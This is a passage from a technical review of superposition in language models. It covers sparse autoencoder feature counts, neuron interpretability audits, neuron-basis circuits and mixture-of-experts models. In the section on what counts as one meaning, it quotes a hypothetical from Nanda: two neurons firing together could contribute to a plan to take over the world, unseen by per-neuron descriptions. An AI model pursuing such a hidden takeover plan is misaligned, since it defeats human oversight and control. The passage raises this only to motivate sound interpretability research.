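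This result could mean that features per dimension rise with size, or that the larger model has more features active at once. Every autoencoder in the table could use only 32 latents per token, and this limit would reduce accuracy more for a model with more features active per token, whatever its total number of features. On Llama 3.1 8B, another design with about 100 active latents and the same 32,000-entry dictionary explained 0.763 of the variance, compared with 0.680 for the design in the table. That difference exceeds the gap between the two Qwen3 models, so the limit could easily explain the gap. Explained variance also varied by layer, from 0.681 to 0.713 across three layers of Llama. The main experiments used a single training run for each setting.

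OpenAI's result, which also used 32 active latents throughout, has the same ambiguity. Both studies suggest that a larger model's activations are harder to describe with a short list of directions, but they do not show whether this is because the model has more features in total (n) or more features active on each token (k). The distinction matters because n affects the number of features per dimension, while interference depends mostly on k.

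### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

These comparisons assume that a latent is roughly the same thing as a feature, but one feature can produce several latents. Templeton and colleagues, who call this feature splitting, found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each for a narrower concept. The larger dictionaries also contained latents for earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest one, so a larger dictionary divides old concepts and adds new ones. We can't tell from the number of latents how much of the growth comes from splitting and how much from new concepts.

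An autoencoder can even lower its loss by learning more latents than there are features. Suppose a model has two features, each with strength 1 when active, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. When both are active, using a separate latent for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for the combination can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of only √2λ, because the sum of the two directions has length √2. An autoencoder with a spare latent therefore does best with three: one for the first feature alone, one for the second alone and one for both together. These latents reconstruct the activations perfectly, but counting them overstates the number of features.

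Absorption is a related problem that arises when one feature implies another. Every text about dogs is also about animals, so an autoencoder can use fewer active latents by adding the "animal" direction to its "dog" latent and switching off the "animal" latent whenever the "dog" latent is on. A researcher who uses the "animal" latent to find texts about animals will then miss the ones about dogs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how reliably latents respond to texts similar to the ones that activate them, and found that latents in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average. Absorption may be one reason, since a larger dictionary has room for more exceptions like the one for dogs. The trend held even for Matryoshka autoencoders, which are designed to fix problems that appear as dictionaries grow.

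In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random seeds. A single dictionary is therefore closer to a sample of possible latents than to a complete inventory, and two dictionaries of the same size can contain different features.

These errors may also vary with model size, which would distort comparisons between models. Latent counts give the right ratio of features between two models only if both dictionaries have the same number of latents per feature, and the kinds of latents seem to change as models grow. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), the share of latents that respond to just one token fell to about a third of its previous value with each tenfold increase in parameters, though this trend comes from only three models. The share also depended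 on dictionary size, rising from 0.8 to 1.48 percent for GPT-2 Small as the dictionary became eight times larger. A thousand latents from a small model may therefore represent a different number of features than a thousand from a large one.

### Dark matter

The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct is often called dark matter. Losing it can make the model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from their largest autoencoder, the model's predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

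Some of the residue probably consists of features too rare for the dictionary to include, but it is hard to estimate how many, because a modest change in explained variance changes the estimate greatly. Suppose a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 divided by its rank, all features are equally strong when active, and the entire residue comes from missing features. If the 12 million most common features explained 65 percent of the variance, the model would have about 100 billion features. If they explained 75 percent, it would have about 3 billion.

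The residue also has other sources. The penalty on latent strengths makes an autoencoder underestimate them, which causes errors even for features it has found. Gao and colleagues suggest that the 0.20 in their formula may reflect noise with no structure, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture. In either case, a larger model could leave more dark matter without having more features.

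### Curved features

Some features may need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle, with Monday next to both Tuesday and Sunday. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. Circular features violate the assumption that each feature is a single direction. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how feature manifolds affect the feature count.

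They first trained small autoencoders on points from a circle. Four latents, pointing in four directions, can reconstruct the whole circle. But autoencoders with 8 or 24 latents reached a slightly lower loss because each latent covered a shorter arc, so fewer had to be active at once. One circle can take up dozens of latents this way before the loss stops falling.

A dictionary of limited size then faces a choice between covering a common curved feature more finely and adding a latent for a rare feature. In the model that Michaud and colleagues adapted from earlier work on scaling laws, feature i has frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and giving it nᵢ latents reduces its loss to nᵢ^(−β). The best allocation gives each new latent to the feature where it lowers the total loss most. At the optimum, the gain from one more latent is the same for every feature that has any, which makes nᵢ proportional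 to i^(−γ), with

γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If α is smaller than β, γ is below 1, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, D. If α is larger than β, the few most common features take a fixed share of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as D^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times as large would find only 25 times as many features.

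One curved feature is enough to cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and all the others were ordinary directions, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because almost all the other latents were used on the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in language models, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. Their estimates of α are also doubtful. In two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the frequency of latents fell with rank to the power 0.57 and 0.74, so they infer that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula, the exponent for frequency is 1 + α, so these measurements would imply a negative α and no problem. They measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions.

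Two other findings make the problem look less likely. When the points varied in strength as well as position, which is probably more realistic, each manifold used only about two latents per dimension, and adding more brought no benefit. If many latents covered one curve, neighbouring latents would point in nearly the same direction, but very few latents in the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries did. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a near-duplicate, but in the one that Michaud and colleagues examined closely, all of those duplicates were dead.

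### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Researchers usually cite latents' performance on tests as evidence that the latents are real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) checked whether those tests can distinguish a good dictionary from a bad one.

They began with artificial data that had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. On average, 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Counting latents would therefore give the correct number of features even for the three designs that missed more than 90 percent of them.

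They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In the "frozen decoder" version, the latents' directions could not change. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The table compares the soft-frozen version with ordinary training. Interpretability is how accurately a language model predicts which texts activate a latent, given a description of that latent.

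| Test | Ordinary training | Soft-frozen directions |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Even in the near-random dictionaries, some latents seemed to represent abstract concepts, such as kindness. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance, so a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a latent is a feature the model uses.

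The soft-frozen directions are not fully random, though, because they can still move toward real features during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to about 0.6 to a real feature's direction. Two random directions in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder, whose directions could not move, explained only 58 percent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as proof that autoencoders find nothing.

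### An entropy-based count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that depends less on the size of the dictionary, because it gives little weight to latents that are rarely or only weakly active. They first add up each latent's strength over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives its share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

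F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The sum, including the minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If 100 latents have equal shares, F is 100. If four latents have shares of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, F is about 3.4. Bereska and colleagues divide F by the layer's width and treat any result above 1 as superposition.

In 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons, feature counts from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values computed from the networks' weights. In a small network with 64 neurons, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew, provided the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising, which Bereska and colleagues attribute to feature splitting. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

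They therefore recommend using F only to compare networks, with the same autoencoder settings for each. They did this to study adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. During this training, networks with few neurons lost effective features and networks with many neurons gained them. Using the same measure, Bereska and colleagues found no superposition in small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. As they narrowed the sequence-reversing models, effective features per dimension rose from about 0.3 to 1 but no higher. Narrowing the models further reduced F along with the width until the models failed. This is probably because the task keeps most of its features active all the time.

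The study includes only one language model, Pythia-70M, so it cannot show how superposition changes with model size. The result for that model is also unclear. For one MLP layer, the text gives 5,600 effective features (11 per dimension) out of 21,000 active latents, but a figure caption gives 10,000 (20 per dimension).

Comparing F across model sizes is also a problem, because F discounts the rare features that larger models are most likely to add. In the earlier example, a model's width grows from 1,000 to 6,200 and its features from 1 million to 100 million, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank. If an autoencoder found every feature, F would rise from about 11,000 to 143,000. Features per dimension would rise 16-fold, but effective features per dimension would only about double, from 11 to 23. F may still be a better guide to how heavily a layer is used, but it does not measure how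 many features the layer represents.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare several models that were trained on the same data and differ only in width. For each model, researchers would train dictionaries of many sizes, with several limits on the number of active latents, and find the smallest dictionary that reaches a given quality. If the size of that dictionary grew faster than the model's width, and the result did not depend on forcing every model to use the same number of active latents, features per dimension would probably be rising.

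Reconstruction quality needs a careful definition because, under the scaling law for GPT-4, a 10 percent difference in the reducible part of the error corresponds to an almost twofold difference in the number of latents. Explained variance may also be the wrong measure, since the unexplained part could be noise in one model and important features in another. It would be safer to put the reconstructions back into each model and measure how much worse its predictions get.

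Larger dictionaries also need more data. Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of different activations an autoencoder needs grows roughly in proportion to its number of latents, from about 20 million for 16,000 latents to 160 million for 128,000. An autoencoder cannot learn a feature that never appears in its training data, even if training repeats that data many times. If researchers trained every dictionary on the same amount of data, the largest ones would look worse than they are, and so would the results for models that need them.

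Finally, researchers should count only latents that reappear with different random seeds and do clearly better than near-random ones, and they should count the fragments of a split feature as one feature. They could test the whole procedure on artificial data with a known number of features, as Korznikov and colleagues did for individual autoencoders.

None of the studies described here meets all these conditions. OpenAI varied both the model and the dictionary, but fixed the number of active latents and did not publish the models' widths. Koriagin and colleagues used models of known width, but only one dictionary size for the Qwen3 family. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the material for a better test, with public autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. A comparison would have to use several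 dictionary sizes, because one of the released sizes, 262,000 latents, amounts to about 410 latents per dimension in the smallest model (width 640) and 49 in the largest (width 5,376). The Gemma 3 models also differ in depth and in how much text Google trained them on, so even a clear trend across them would not isolate the effect of width.

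## What single neurons show in small and large models

The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder depends on researchers' choices, but neurons are already part of the model, so researchers can also look for superposition by examining neurons directly. Superposition among neurons means that some of them must represent several features. If most neurons in large models represent only one feature, superposition is probably milder than researchers once thought.

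### Early evidence of mixed neurons

In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers had built in 2014. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The OpenAI team also found a car detector that seemed to spread its information over neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later neurons could recover it, and called this superposition.

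By contrast, OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* reported in 2021 that most neurons in a version of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, were readily interpretable. One neuron responded to photos of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man.

Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. A single neuron in one small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from passages that activated it, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent.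 A poor prediction doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic, though, because GPT-4 may have described it badly.

### Probing the same features at seven sizes

Another 2023 experiment tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Researchers trained probes to predict from a layer's neurons whether a text has a certain feature, and allowed each probe to use only a few neurons. If a probe with one neuron does almost as well as a probe with many, the feature seems to have its own neuron. If accuracy keeps improving as the probe gets more neurons, the feature is spread across several neurons.

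On average, the features were concentrated in fewer neurons in larger models. Some gained a dedicated neuron only once the model was large enough. Others split from one broad feature in a small model into several narrower ones in a larger model. Many stayed the same or changed with no clear trend. Within a model, early layers represented many word pairs, such as "social security", with combinations of neurons that each responded to many other things, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties, such as the language of a text.

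This is evidence against the idea that larger models spread every feature over more neurons. However, the researchers tested the same features in every model, and only features they could think of and find enough examples of. A larger model could give these fairly common features their own neurons and still spread its additional, rarer features over many neurons. The number of features per neuron could then rise even though every tested feature became easier to find.

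### Recursive generalization

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that he and his colleagues misread the early evidence. Looking again at the cat-and-car neuron, he noticed that the images all contained a V-shaped outline. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. He also now says that the network wasn't storing the car feature across dog neurons, because no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

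Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts responding to related things, and can then start responding to things related to those. One neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

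As Cammarata describes superposition, a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time. Superposition predicts that a network with too little room will have more arbitrary mixtures, whereas recursive generalization predicts that it will have broader concepts. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broader concepts in the smaller ones. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for particular kinds.

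He also changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original network, but 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. Because the number of neurons stayed the same, this is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make the original layer hard to interpret.

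It is weaker evidence about language models. InceptionV1 sorts images into about 1,000 categories, and its last layer originally had 1,024 neurons, so it had little need for superposition there. A language model has to handle many more rare names and facts. InceptionV1's early layers also provide contrary evidence. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to them and found curve detectors at angles for which researchers had found no single neuron. This suggests the network represents some features with combinations of neurons.

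Recursive generalization is also more compatible with superposition than Cammarata's contrast suggests. Features that share dimensions can be related, like "December" and "Christmas" in the small networks of Prieto and colleagues, and the "diy" neuron could be a similar case. The layer represents two features that overlap on this neuron if later layers can use other neurons to distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself", but the neuron represents one broad feature if later layers treat them as the same thing. We can't tell which is true from a list of texts that activate the neuron, because the list doesn't show what later layers do with the neuron's output.

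### Audits of language models

Cammarata and his colleagues have also used current AI tools to re-examine neurons in language models. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata judged about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL to have one main meaning. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the team estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

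A neuron's positive and negative activations are called its two poles. GPT-2's neurons barely go below zero, so only the positive pole matters. In Qwen3 and most other recent models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other sum. The product can be large with either sign. The neuron adds a multiple of its fixed vector to the stream when the product is positive and subtracts one when the product is negative. The two poles can therefore respond to different inputs and have opposite effects.

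If 90 percent of poles have one job, the share of neurons with one job could be much lower. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would have a single job at each pole, and even those could have two jobs in total. If a neuron represented one thing with positive activations and an unrelated thing with negative ones, both its poles would pass the audit. But it would still be an example of superposition, since it would store two features as h = f₁ − f₂, as in the two-feature example at the start. A layer of such neurons would represent twice as many features as it has neurons, even though each pole had only one job. For many neurons, the two poles may instead be opposite ends of one property, like pointed and round shapes for the V-shape neuron. The published percentages don't show how common each case is.

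The audits are also weak evidence about the effect of size. The rise from 1.7 percent to 70 percent in GPT-2 XL reflects a different standard as well as better tools, since both audits examined the same model. In 2023, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations accurately, but in the new audit a neuron only needed to have one main meaning. *I Can See Everything* therefore rejects the comparison between 1.7 percent and 90 percent. The difference between 70 percent in GPT-2 XL and 90 percent in Qwen3-32B is too large to be sampling error, which for 500 neurons is about 4 percentage points either way. But the two models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, and one figure counts neurons while the other counts poles.

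Cammarata claims that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, a larger model would use its extra neurons to divide concepts more finely, and the number of features per neuron would stay about the same. His experiments on InceptionV1 support this for image models, and the features that split in the Pythia models fit the same pattern. He also reports results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and says that a companion paper will give more detail.

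### The companion paper

That paper appeared in November 2026, but its experiments used a much smaller model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata (2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. They tested whether neurons are sparse, whether a short description can cover what a neuron does, and whether the description predicts when it will fire.

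In a test of sparsity, setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the model's chosen experts to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

Tigges and colleagues then examined what the strong activations do. They traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases where it plays the same part, rather than grouping the texts that activate it by topic. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A few did not fit this pattern, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

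Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model was 95 percent accurate at telling random text from passages in which the neuron fires. When Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off and put back only its strong activations, simulated from the description, they repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. They also used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

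These tests are more demanding than asking whether a neuron seems to have one meaning, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5 percent of the time, both on passages where the neuron fires strongly and on those where it doesn't. In ordinary text, the judge would wrongly flag more than 50 passages for every one it flagged correctly.

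### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

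A loose definition makes the claim hard to test, because a determined person can find something in common between almost any two things. Cammarata suggests trying to describe a neuron without listing nouns, so that "cats and cars" might become "V shapes". Sometimes this reveals a real connection. He found a neuron that responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses, and to some Bengali text. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed "pr" words there too. But without a comparison, we can't tell how often an equally convincing description could be found for an arbitrary mixture. Researchers could give the same labellers artificial neurons, each made by combining the activations of two unrelated neurons, and count how many they judged to have one main function.

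The answer also depends on how finely researchers divide meanings. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break a neuron's description into separately testable conditions, then groups similar ones. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a version of this method found about five groups per neuron. A neuron might have one group for causation and another for preposition use. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's 90 percent, since a neuron with one main function and four minor variations of it would count as having five groups by *NeuronScope*'s method but one function by Cammarata's.

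*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use. A unit may count as having one meaning if

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description covers its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role in the model;
- it cannot be split into smaller parts.

A neuron can pass the test of a single causal role but fail the test of coherent inputs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output the token "John".

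Shone and Dunlap use the second kind of test. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so if that vector combines the directions of two unrelated concepts, the neuron adds both whenever it fires. They found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The result is good evidence that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once, but it doesn't show that each neuron is active for only one reason. Two unrelated features that activate the same neuron and have the same effect on the output would count as one concept in this test.

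Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices. A big one is how weak an activation to count. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says that he included an overall figure because early readers felt lost without one, and that it is only a rough guide. In sets of neurons that he examined more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures if he counted only strong activations, though a neuron that is not an arbitrary mixture may still have more than one job.

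Nanda also worries that a description could be right about most of a neuron's behaviour but leave out something important, and that neurons can do things together that none of their descriptions would suggest. In Hindustan Times, he gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that contributes to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 percent of poles left unexplained amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000.

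### Circuits made of neurons

Counting how many neurons a model needs for a particular task avoids arguments over labels. If the model spreads each concept over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons should need many more units than one made of sparse autoencoder latents, which are each supposed to isolate one concept. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared the two in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) and found that circuits made of neurons were as sparse as those made of latents. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement.

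This undermines one of the main practical reasons for replacing neurons with latents, but it is less decisive about superposition. Latents are imperfect approximations of features, so matching their performance doesn't show that neurons correspond to the true features. A circuit also covers only the inputs for one task. A neuron could belong to a small circuit for grammar and another for chemistry, and each circuit would look sparse even though the neuron had two unrelated functions.

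Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons at once, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This looks more like the model having several ways to reach the same answer than like it storing the fact across unrelated neurons.

### How many neurons a token needs

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent.

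The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of dense models, which run all their neurons on every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But the number needed rose in every family, because larger models have so many more neurons.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
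| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share fits the claim that neurons become narrower. If a model keeps 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token, the average neuron is kept on 21.5 percent of tokens, compared with 37.9 percent in the smallest model. That is still far too often for a neuron that only detects the Titanic. Either many neurons respond to a broad range of inputs, or the weak activations that the audits mostly leave out contribute usefully to the model's output.

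The rising number of neurons needed per token matters because interference depends mostly on k, the number of features active at once. Nobody has measured k directly in these models, and the neuron count is only a rough substitute, because several neurons may contribute to one feature. The test may also exaggerate the increase. Larger models start from a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise is a smaller absolute increase for them and leaves less room for error. Even so, these results make it risky to assume that a larger model has about as many features active at once as a small one.

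inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues' main sparsity figure leaves out part of the model. Besides the experts it chooses for each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Including it, their method keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent. Ranking all of the neurons together reduces this to 12 percent for the same rise in loss. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test the 90 percent claim.

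### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for this combination in models close to full capacity. One reason is that interference would become too large if a model used superposition everywhere, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons.

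The need for compression in the stream grows with depth. Each layer usually has a few times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the total number of neurons per dimension is that ratio multiplied by the number of layers. For the hundredfold increase in parameters considered earlier, depth and neurons per dimension both rise about 2.6-fold. The table shows the figures for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models.

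| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 640 | 5,376 |
| Layers | 18 | 62 |
| Neurons | 37,000 | 1.3 million |
| Neurons per dimension | 58 | 248 |
| Neurons needed per token, per dimension | 22 | 53 |
| The same, for an average layer | 1.2 | 0.9 |

If each neuron wrote a different feature and all the features stayed in the residual stream, the larger model would have about four times as many features per dimension as the small one by the last layer. Superposition could then increase greatly in the residual stream even if the MLP neurons stayed clean. It would also be very useful at both sizes, because without it the stream would have separate dimensions for the features of only one in 58 neurons in the small model and one in 248 in the large one. These estimates of features per dimension are upper limits, since different neurons can write the same feature.

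Interference is harder to predict. The expected squared error of a linear readout is roughly k/m, where k is the number of active features and m is the width. If we count each needed neuron as one active feature and assume that features stay in the residual stream, the error grows about 2.4-fold from the smallest model to the largest. If later layers instead erase each feature soon after an earlier layer writes it, the number of needed neurons in an average layer is a better estimate of k, and the error falls by about 30 percent.

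When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A feature written by an early layer could therefore remain readable much later, although this doesn't show that it usually does. Measuring how long features last in models of several sizes would help determine whether interference rises or falls as models grow.

Not all researchers who favour studying neurons expect that to be enough. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable but expects researchers to need a different tool for the residual stream. Studying neurons can weaken the case for superposition in the MLPs, but it cannot show how many features are in the residual stream, because the stream has no neurons.

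## How architecture and training change the amount of superposition

Two models with the same number of parameters can differ in how many neurons they have, how many of those neurons run on each token, and how many of their weights are zero. Researchers have varied each of these, and the results suggest that size alone does not determine how much superposition a model has.

### Mixture-of-experts models

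A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its blocks of neurons, called experts, on each token. A small component called the router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Mixtral 8x7B runs a quarter of its experts on each token, and Qwen3-30B-A3B runs about 6 percent.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (Anthropic, 2022) predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. Suppose one neuron serves two unrelated features, each active on 1 percent of tokens. A dense model runs every neuron on every token, so giving each feature its own neuron would double the computation. But if a model ran only the neurons that fire, the shared neuron would run on about 2 percent of tokens and two separate neurons would run on 1 percent each, so separating the features would take no extra computation and would stop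 them from interfering. Real mixture-of-experts models get only part of this saving, because a neuron runs whenever the router selects its expert, even if that neuron doesn't fire.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction by adding experts and a router to the 2022 toy network. It compared four networks that compressed 100 equally important features into a total of 20 dimensions.

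| Network | Experts active per input | Dimensions active per input |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 20 dimensions | – | 20 |
| 4 experts with 5 dimensions each | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts with 2 dimensions each | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts with 1 dimension each | 5 | 5 |

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts had fewer. The dense network also had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Some of its advantage may come from using four or five times as many dimensions on each input.

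Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the fall in superposition to the small share of experts that are active. But in this comparison that share hardly changed (20 to 25 percent), while the experts became more numerous and narrower. Narrower experts could reduce superposition by themselves, because a one-dimensional expert can cleanly separate at most two features, by giving them opposite directions, whereas a wider layer can fit more features per dimension. Their other experiments varied the share of active experts, but with only two or three features.

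Routing may do more to reduce interference than to reduce features per dimension. In a smaller example with six dimensions in total, the dense network represented 10 features and a network of three experts represented 8. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but only features in the same expert could interfere in the other network, because only one expert was active at a time. A network could avoid superposition completely by having one expert for every combination of features that might occur together. For 100 features with five active at once, this would take about 75 million experts.

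### Are experts' neurons cleaner in trained models?

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 language models. As in the earlier experiment on the Pythia models, they trained probes on 1 to 64 neurons to recognise each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code. In mixture-of-experts models, the best single neuron often did nearly as well as 64 neurons. In dense models with a similar number of active parameters, single neurons did much worse. The difference was larger in models that ran a smaller share of their experts. Total size does not seem to explain the difference, because OLMoE-1B-7B, which runs 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters on each token, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B.

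But the method may favour mixture-of-experts models. An expert's probes are trained and tested only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert, so the router has already done some of the sorting. This also makes the test sets small. Herbst and colleagues collected 5,000 tokens per concept, so an expert that receives 6 percent of them gets about 300, of which about 75 are for testing. They report the result for the best expert in the whole model, so a model with many experts has more chances of a lucky result.

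They also balanced the examples with and without the concept before this filtering, which may be another problem. If 95 percent of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always answers "yes" would score 0.97 out of 1 on their accuracy measure, unless they rebalanced the examples afterwards. All these effects could grow as routing becomes sparser, which might explain part of the trend. A fairer test would choose the expert on separate data and give the dense model's probes the same tokens.

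*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for experts on features related to personalisation. It also probes only the tokens routed to each expert and selects the best expert by test accuracy, so it doesn't resolve these doubts. The neuron audit by Tigges and colleagues, described earlier, had no dense model for comparison. Experts also don't separate subjects completely. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the neurons most important for one domain overlap with those for others. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean superposition, because a neuron that handles commas could be useful in every domain and still represent only one feature.

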